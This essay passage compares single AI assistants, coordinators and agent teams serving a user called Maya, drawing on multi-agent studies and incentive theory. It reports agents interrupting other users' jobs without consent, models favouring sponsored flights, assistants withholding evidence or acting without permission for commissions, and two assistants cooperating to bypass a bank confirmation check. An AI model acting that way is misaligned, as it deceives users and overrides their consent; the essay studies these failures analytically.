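Unlike an ideal assistant, a language model can overlook a fact in a long text. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the text that a small Qwen model had to reason about. A single agent did better than a chain of agents when they replaced 30 percent of the tokens with random ones, but the chain did clearly better at 70 percent. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics hurt both, but the single agent stayed ahead. An ordinary cluttered mailbox may therefore be a weaker reason to divide the work among several assistants than it seems.

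A single assistant can also get help without giving up its overall view. It can start subagents, which are temporary helpers with their own context, and read only their results. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026) argues that subagents are useful mainly for what they keep out of the main agent's context, rather than for the time they save.

Parallel work can still save a lot of time. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) reports that parallel searching cut the time Anthropic's research system needed for complex questions by up to 90 percent. The system also scored 90.2 percent higher than a single Claude Opus 4 on Anthropic's own test, but it used 3.75 times as many tokens, so extra computation may explain much of that gain. Maya could benefit from parallel work without using three suppliers, since one assistant could send subagents to look at flights,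 hotels and insurance at the same time.

Independent checks are a better reason to keep a second assistant. Suppose an assistant misreads a flight date 5 percent of the time. If a second one reads the confirmation with the same accuracy and independent errors, both will be wrong only 0.25 percent of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, as they might when a model checks its own work, both will be wrong 3.6 percent of the time. (These figures are illustrative.)

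But agents rarely check each other unprompted. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents worked for separate principals, sometimes with a shared goal. No agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Discussion can also do harm. In one case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. Maya would have to tell the second assistant to read the airline's confirmation itself, preferably before it sees the first one's conclusion.

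The argument also assumes that moving information is always possible and has no drawbacks. Maya's employer may not allow her work email into a private assistant, and a single assistant would reduce her privacy in the same way as a shared memory. The payoff u in the inequality measures only the results of the assistants' actions, so it leaves out this loss of privacy. If she cares enough about privacy, she may prefer a team that makes slightly worse decisions.

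Separate permissions can also protect the user. In the earlier example of the bank's confirmation code, two assistants had to cooperate to get around a check meant for Maya. One assistant with access to both her email and her accounts could do it alone. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code lists enforcing constraints as one use of subagents, so a single product can keep some permissions separate. However, this doesn't hide any information from the company that runs the product.

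### One coordinator or an agent for each user

*Worse Together* is a large direct comparison of one agent with many, although its agents served different people. Paliskara and colleagues built 77 scenarios in four environments, and in each one several users needed the same limited resource:

- Researchers share an overnight budget of AI tokens.
- Urgent patients need appointments at a clinic that is already fully booked.
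- Groups of people share a food order, a restaurant reservation or a trip.
- Programmers try to get their fixes into a software release before a deadline.

The study compared a coordinator, which received every user's request, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The agents could exchange messages in some teams but not in others. Most scenarios ran 20 times in each arrangement, with up to five models.

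The token budget produced some of the largest gaps. In one scenario, four researchers had a budget of 100 million tokens but jobs that needed 288 million, so somebody had to decide which jobs mattered most. The table shows the value of the completed jobs as a percentage of the value achieved by the best possible plan, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Coordinator | Team with messages | Silent team |
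|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

As teams that could exchange messages grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a good total score can hide behavior that users would object to.

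In the shared orders and bookings, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honored it about twice as often as the teams whose agents messaged each other. In 94 to 99 percent of completed team runs, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in context in time in only 47 to 67 percent. The agents had communicated but still acted too early, much as Maya's travel assistant did with her Denver flight.

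The clinic tested what happens when facts about one patient reach different agents. In half the scenarios, the patient gave all the urgent information in one call. In the other half, it arrived over two to five calls, some from relatives or other people with their own agents. The next table shows how often the clinic both saw the patient in time and rebooked whoever had to make room.

| Model | Coordinator, facts together | Team, facts together | Coordinator, facts scattered | Team, facts scattered |
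|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, scattering the facts widened the gap between coordinator and team from 4 points to 36. It made little difference for Opus 5, because missing facts were not its teams' main problem. When Opus 5 teams missed a patient whose facts were scattered, the acting agent had all the urgent facts in 57 percent of cases. Many of these agents booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

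Better instructions fixed most of this. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to book urgent patients for the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. Across both kinds of scenario, the Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for the coordinator. The Sonnet 5 teams rose from 65.3 to 91.8 percent, compared with 74.2 percent for the coordinator. The coordinator apparently had only its original instructions, so better ones might have improved its results too.

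### What carries over to one person

The token results probably overstate what Maya would lose by having several assistants. An agent that represents a researcher with a minor job has some reason to keep that researcher's share of the budget, but Maya's assistants have no such reason because they all try to do what is best for her.

The software release suggests, however, that loyalty to different users was only part of the problem. The ordinary teams achieved about 80 percent of the best possible value, compared with about 92 percent for the coordinator. The teams' agents seldom added fixes in order of importance. When Opus 5 agents learned the release manager's priorities, they reached about 97 percent, even with nobody in charge. Sonnet 5 agents did about as well once they were also told which fix to drop. The agents followed a ranking when they were given one but hadn't produced one themselves.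 Maya's assistants could have the same difficulty if she never says whether a free Sunday matters more to her than finishing her taxes.

The clinic's scattered facts are closer to Maya's situation because they concern a single person's needs. Late messages would also affect her assistants, whatever their goals. The size of the teams doesn't carry over, since the clinic scenarios had between 17 and 52 agents and she has three.

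### Agents that share a goal

Other studies remove the conflict between users. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and design:

- In independent teams, agents worked alone and a final step joined their answers.
- In centralized teams, one agent directed the others.
- In decentralized teams, the agents debated with each other.
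- Hybrid teams had a director and some direct messages between members.

All had the same tools and the same overall budget for reasoning.

| Task | Single agent's score | Change with a team, from worst design to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
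| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

On average, teams scored 0.3 percent lower than a single agent, but the results depended on how easily the task could be divided. Financial analysis divides easily, because one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object, while teams assigned separate agents to look up the recipe and to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

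Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 percent of the time, since there is less left to gain. This is only a rough guide, because the study's results include exceptions in both directions. A decentralized team did slightly better than a single agent on the office tasks, even though the single agent scored well above 45 percent. A centralized team did much worse on the command-line tasks, where the single agent scored below that level. Their full statistical model explained only about 37 percent of the variation in scores on new cases, although it correctly predicted the best design 87 percent of the time. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and newer ones will exceed 45 percent on many more tasks.

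Tran and Kiela also gave single agents and teams the same number of reasoning tokens to answer questions that require several facts. With 1,000 tokens, a single agent answered 41.8 percent correctly on average, compared with 38.8 percent for debating agents. With 10,000 tokens, the difference almost vanished, at 42.6 and 42.0 percent, so the single agent's advantage was mostly that it needed fewer tokens to reach similar accuracy.

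Xu and colleagues tested their proof with GPT-4o mini. When one copy played all the roles in an existing workflow, it scored from about 4 points below the separate agents to 1 point above them on six standard tests. The estimated cost was usually lower, falling from $1.44 to $0.53 on one set of questions, because the model didn't have to process the same text again for each role. The single copy also matched the separate agents on a test of travel planning. A mixture of two different models did not beat the best single-model arrangement by more than 0.4 points on any test. The models were small and old, and the mixture was designed automatically, so the result is weak evidence about a well-chosen pair of current assistants.

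In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 records of agents at work in seven popular systems. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross-purposes, and inadequate checking of results. They concluded that better models alone wouldn't fix all of these, just as a badly organized company can fail even with capable employees.

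Their data came from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, but some of the failures have persisted. In the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, lead agents often contacted no other agents unless the task named the one that had a missing document. Some reported that a file was "not provided" when another agent had it, and many submitted their work before the replies arrived.

Developers' advice in 2026 has also shifted toward fewer agents. In October, Anthropic published guidance that recommends folding some subagents into the main agent and giving it information and tools as it needs them, which can improve quality and reduce cost and delay. Willison (2026) warns programmers against dividing work among dozens of specialist agents, since the main agent can review its own work if it has enough tokens.

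Large teams are still useful for some tasks. In November, Anthropic reported that 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 had reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem using a shared database. A formal proof suits a large team unusually well because software can check each piece before anyone relies on it, which isn't possible for a judgment such as whether Maya would like a hotel.

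### Arrangements in between

Maya could keep her specialists and add a coordinator that assigns their work and combines their reports. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) models this arrangement as a game between a manager and its workers, which becomes a Dec-POMDP if they all share one payoff. In tests on 20 projects, managers based on GPT-5 struggled to reach the goals, respect the constraints and finish quickly at the same time.

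A coordinator can keep track of facts that individual agents lose. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, centralized teams failed to use an established fact in 8.3 percent of cases, compared with 15.8 to 25.2 percent for single agents. But the teams took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for single agents. Letting agents also message each other directly raised the average to 44.3 turns and the rate of coordination failures from 1.8 to 12.4 percent. On the web-searching task, the specialists' capability mattered more than the coordinator's, so Maya shouldn't save money on the specialists.

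A lead can also help without controlling anything. Paliskara and colleagues added an extra agent with no jobs of its own to the token-budget teams. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it could only give advice. Teams with either kind of lead did better than leaderless teams of every size. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value, they also beat the single coordinator in groups of four and eight, though not in the largest groups. An advisory lead would suit Maya if she wanted help setting priorities without letting another assistant spend her money.

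In the shared orders, allowing only a lead to check out worked no better than rerunning the scenario. But blocking the purchase until the buying agent had read its messages rescued 73 percent of the failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46 percent for a plain rerun.

Finally, the assistants could work as equals and keep shared notes. In the clinic, silent Opus 5 teams that could read and write patient notes succeeded 81.0 percent of the time, versus 69.5 percent for teams that could also send messages. Notes were probably enough there because each belonged to one patient, so an agent knew where to look. The silent teams with the token budget had no such notes and achieved almost nothing.

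The next table matches these arrangements to features of a task. The evidence is strongest for the first two rows, and the others rest on fewer experiments or on the theory.

| Feature of the task | Arrangement it favors | Example for Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Each step depends on the one before | One assistant | Rearranging a trip after a cancelled flight |
| Large parts that can proceed separately | A coordinator with specialists, or one assistant with subagents | Comparing neighborhoods, schools and mortgages before a move |
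| Several actions have to match | One assistant, or a coordinator | Choosing when to leave work and when to fly |
| Many tasks compete for one limited resource | A lead that sets priorities | Deciding what gets done on a free Sunday |
| Mostly separate tasks with a few facts in common | Equals with shared notes | Paying bills and accepting invitations |
| A costly mistake that is easy to verify | A separate assistant that checks the source | Confirming the payee of a large transfer |

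For Maya, this suggests combining the calendar and travel assistants, because flights, hotels and meetings constantly affect one another. The money assistant could stay separate, since paying bills rarely requires reading her email, and she has good reason to keep her bank accounts away from an assistant that does. The two assistants would still need to share a short record of bookings, refusals and uncertain dates.

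## Assistants that do not fully share the person's goal

For every arrangement so far, we have assumed that all the assistants rank outcomes as Maya would. A travel assistant might rank them differently because its maker earns more from some bookings than others, or because its training gave it a slightly wrong picture of what she values.

### Evidence of supplier bias

The most relevant test for Maya also involved booking flights. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, told 23 models that their operator earned a commission from certain airlines and suggested, but did not require, that they favor those airlines. When a user asked for a flight, 18 of the models recommended a sponsored one more than half the time, although it cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. The rate was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 percent for GPT-5.1 and 28 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus. On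 average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64 percent of users who seemed well off and 49 percent of those who didn't, so an architect like Maya might get worse advice than most. Newer models may behave differently.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reproduced experiments of this kind with twelve models. A user request of about thirty tokens removed the effect in all twelve, except when the sponsored product was harmful. Maya could use such a request when she asks for advice, but it wouldn't help with bookings an assistant makes without talking to her.

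Biased advice can change what people choose without clearly making them worse off. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments that Salvi and others ran with 2,012 people. A persuasive chatbot led many more of them to pick sponsored e-books than ordinary search placement did. But when participants could swap their book for a dollar, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they valued it.

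Models may also favor their own makers, but the evidence is mixed. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models overwhelmingly linked positive words to their own companies rather than to competitors. In a forecasting test in *Value Leakage* (2026), GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 didn't favor OpenAI.

### What a commission breaks

With the payoffs used earlier, the non-refundable ticket to Lisbon is the better choice for Maya if the probability p that she puts price first is above 71 percent. Suppose the travel assistant's payoff is hers plus a $30 commission on that ticket. The assistant then prefers the ticket if

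80p − 200(1 − p) + 30 > 0,

which is true whenever p is above 61 percent. The two of them disagree only when p is between 61 and 71 percent. An assistant that earned no commission but overrated cheap tickets by $30 would behave in the same way.

The first problem is that an assistant with a different goal may not share its evidence truthfully. Suppose the money assistant puts p at 75 percent and is about to buy the ticket, while the travel assistant has evidence that would lower p to 65 percent. If the travel assistant keeps quiet, Maya loses $18 on average, but the travel assistant's own payoff rises by $12. The proof that free messages never hurt depends on everyone wanting the same decision after pooling their evidence. The common information method has a similar weakness, since an assistant with a different payoff may have no reason to follow its prescription.

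A commission also gives an assistant less reason to ask permission. The travel assistant's question about the earlier flight from Denver was worth $31 to Maya, minus $15 for the interruption. If the assistant earned a commission on the change, it would also count the 42 percent chance that she says no and it earns nothing. It would prefer to change the flight without asking if the commission were above about $37.

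Permissions and spending limits enforced by software still work, because they don't depend on what an assistant prefers.

### Paying for honest reports

Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, asked how the head of a firm could get managers who care about their own pay to behave like a team. Each manager knows the conditions in one unit and reports them to the head, who then makes a decision that affects every unit, such as how to divide a scarce resource. A manager who is paid according to his own unit's profit may lie to get a larger share. Groves compared three rules for paying managers:

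- Pay a wage to each manager who did the right thing, and nothing to the others. The head would have to know what the right thing was, which is hard when that depends on the managers' reports.
- Pay each manager a fixed share of the firm's total profit. The head needs to know only the total, but one manager's mistake reduces everybody's pay.
- Let each manager keep his own unit's profit, add what the head expects the rest of the firm to earn given all the reports, and subtract a constant.

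Write vᵢ for the profit of unit i and Aᵢ for the constant. Under the last rule, manager i receives

vᵢ + E[sum of everyone else's profits | reports] − Aᵢ.

Suppose Maya has one free hour on Sunday. Only her travel assistant knows that spending it on travel plans is worth 40 to her, and only her money assistant knows that spending it on taxes is worth 60. If each assistant gets credit only for its own task, the travel assistant can gain by claiming that its task is worth 100. Under Groves's rule, it receives 60 plus a constant if it tells the truth and the hour goes to taxes, but only 40 plus the same constant if it lies and gets the hour.

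Groves proved that each manager does best by reporting truthfully and making the right decisions, provided the others do too. The proof requires that the units affect one another only through the head's decision, and that each unit's conditions are independent of the others'.

Maya's assistants meet neither condition. One assistant's flight booking can make another's worthless, and all their evidence is about the same θ. An assistant could raise its own reward by reporting that Maya loves spending money, because that would raise the forecast of what the others will achieve. Sharing the total avoids this problem because it rewards the actual result instead of a forecast.

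### What could take the place of pay

Groves points out that the payment can be a "success indicator" rather than money. For software, it could be a reward during training that depends on how Maya's whole trip turns out instead of how many bookings the assistant makes. After release, it could be a subscription that she cancels if her assistants, taken together, serve her badly. Both require somebody to measure the total result, but Maya may never find out about a cheaper flight that her assistant didn't mention.

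The reward also has to outweigh the commission. In the Lisbon example, staying silent earns the supplier $30 and costs Maya $18 on average. For honesty to be more profitable, the supplier would have to bear 1.67 times her loss. It would be simpler to ban the commission or give it to Maya.

*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) suggests treating conversational agents as fiduciaries, like trustees who must act in someone else's interest. They would have to disclose a conflict of interest, remove it or decline to help. Disclosure would at least let Maya's money assistant be more cautious about what the travel assistant reports and what it leaves out.

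### Competition between biased assistants

Maya might get good advice even if none of her assistants fully shares her goal. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) models several suppliers that each want to influence one user's decision. Each supplier commits to a conversation rule, which determines what its assistant will say in any situation. The user learns these rules, talks to the assistants and then chooses an action.

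Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a when the state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be the payoff of supplier i. The main condition is that some weighted average of the suppliers' payoffs comes close to hers:

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every a and y.

The weights wᵢ are zero or more and add up to 1, and c is any constant. The set of all such averages is called the convex hull of the suppliers' payoffs. The user's payoff can be close to this set even if it is far from every individual supplier's.

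Suppose also that a perfectly aligned assistant could lead the user to the best action given everything she and the assistants know. Collina and colleagues prove that she then does at most 2ε worse in every Nash equilibrium than she would with the perfectly aligned assistant.

In the proof, one supplier hypothetically switches to the conversation rule of a perfectly aligned assistant. The user would then learn her best action, whichever supplier switched. In equilibrium, no supplier can gain by switching, so the weighted average of their payoffs can't rise. Since that average stays within ε of her payoff, apart from the constant, she can gain at most 2ε from the switch.

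The same bound holds if she evaluates all the assistants and then uses only the best one. In this case, even a perfectly aligned assistant might be unable to lead her to the best action. Another result covers users who sometimes choose badly, with extra terms for their mistakes.

### Biases that cancel and biases that don't

Suppose two travel assistants advise Maya on a hotel in Denver. Assistant A's maker earns $30 if she stays at the North Hotel, and assistant B's maker earns $30 if she stays at the South Hotel.

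| | Worth to Maya | Worth to A | Worth to B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Hotel | $100 | $130 | $100 | $115 |
| South Hotel | $110 | $110 | $140 | $125 |

For both hotels, the average is exactly $15 above Maya's own value, so ε is zero. B has a reason to show her that the South Hotel is better, and A would have a reason to show her if the North Hotel were better.

Now suppose both makers earn $30 on any hotel, and a friend has offered Maya a spare room worth $115 to her. Both assistants value the room at $115, the North Hotel at $130 and the South Hotel at $140. Neither gains by mentioning the room, and no choice of weights removes a bias they share. The smallest possible ε is $15, so the theorem's bound on Maya's loss is $30. She would lose $5 by staying at the South Hotel instead of in the spare room.

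Assistants can also share a bias that nobody paid for. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to recommend skincare products. When all the products had the same specifications, the models chose well-known brands every time. A competitor's rating advantage of less than a tenth of a star was enough to remove this bias.

Even opposite biases cancel only if the suppliers take each other into account. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who earns 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and who initially thinks the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The prosecutor always wants a conviction and the defense attorney an acquittal, but their payoffs add up to the judge's. If each assumes that the judge listens to nobody else, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defense attorney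 calls every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones innocent. The judge earns 5/3 on average, compared with 2 if she knew the truth.

### How close the averages come

To test the convex hull condition, Collina and colleagues had a model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios and treated its answers as the user's values. They created 100 imperfect copies by rewording its instructions. The best weighted average of the copies had a mean squared error about 52 percent lower than the best single copy. In a similar test against people's average film ratings, the error was about 71 percent lower. A simple average did worse than the best single copy on the films, so giving every assistant's opinion equal weight could serve Maya worse than relying on the best one. Weighted averages of nine models also matched individual people's survey answers better than any single model did.

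These tests show that a good average can exist, but not that real suppliers would compete as the theory predicts. In separate simulations with up to six suppliers, the user's worst equilibrium payoff never fell below the theoretical bound, and adding a second supplier usually helped considerably.

### What the result requires

The theory makes demanding assumptions about the user, who must know how each assistant would behave, draw correct conclusions from what it tells her and then choose well. She must also make the decision herself. If a biased travel assistant can charge Maya's card without asking, a competitor's better advice may come too late. Her three assistants also do different jobs, so there would be no competition over flights unless she got a second opinion.

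Collusion is another problem, because a Nash equilibrium rules out only the gains that one supplier could make by changing its own rule alone. If two hotel-booking companies with opposite biases agreed to share their commissions, they would end up with the same bias.

Common training could have the same effect. Collina and colleagues show that the assistants' unbiased errors average out if they are independent. For a decision with two actions and two possible states, their formula gives a figure of 254 assistants for a 95 percent chance that ε is at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fewer may be enough in practice, but errors from shared training data wouldn't average out however many assistants she had.

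The theorem also assumes that all the assistants have the same evidence. A follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), allows each supplier to have private information, but its guarantee covers only what a perfectly aligned supplier could achieve with the information they all share. For Maya, that would exclude the email about swapping weeks of leave. The follow-up also finds that competition works better when suppliers can tailor their assistants to each user. If they must offer everyone the same assistant, users can learn almost nothing useful in some equilibria.

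### Separating bias from poor cooperation

When Maya's trip goes wrong, the cause may be an assistant's bias or a failure to work together. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study games in which several people each have an agent that acts for them. They define four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- Individual alignment is how closely an agent's preferences match those of its principal.
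- Individual capability is how much of the payoff within its reach an agent secures, given what the others do.
- Collective alignment is how closely the agents' preferences match each other.
- Collective capability is how far the agents improve on their worst equilibrium toward the best total they could achieve.

Perfect scores for individual alignment and individual capability provably don't guarantee a good result. For example, two self-driving cars can each follow their passenger's wishes and still cause a traffic jam by taking the same road.

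Sourbut and colleagues leave the case of several agents with one principal to future work. Under their definitions, if every assistant is perfectly aligned with Maya, the assistants are also perfectly aligned with each other, which brings back the shared-payoff team problem. Any remaining loss must then come from limited capability. But assistants can also be aligned with each other without being aligned with her.

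Two earlier examples show the difference. When Maya's assistants both kept records in the spreadsheet, their alignment was perfect. They earned 6, while their worst equilibrium earned 3.75 and their best possible result was 10, so their collective capability was (6 − 3.75)/(10 − 3.75), or 0.36. Telling them both to use the calendar would fix this. The assistants that earned a commission on any hotel also agreed perfectly with each other, but their individual alignment with Maya was only about 0.15, using the version of the measure from the paper's experiments. Helping them cooperate better would not get her the spare room.

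In simulations, Sourbut and colleagues found that alignment was much easier to estimate from limited data than capability was. To measure capability, an observer must see the agents act both alone and together and know what else they could have achieved. To check alignment, Maya could compare her ranking of some past trips with each assistant's. A biased assistant might give the ranking she wants to hear, so the bookings it made would be better evidence.
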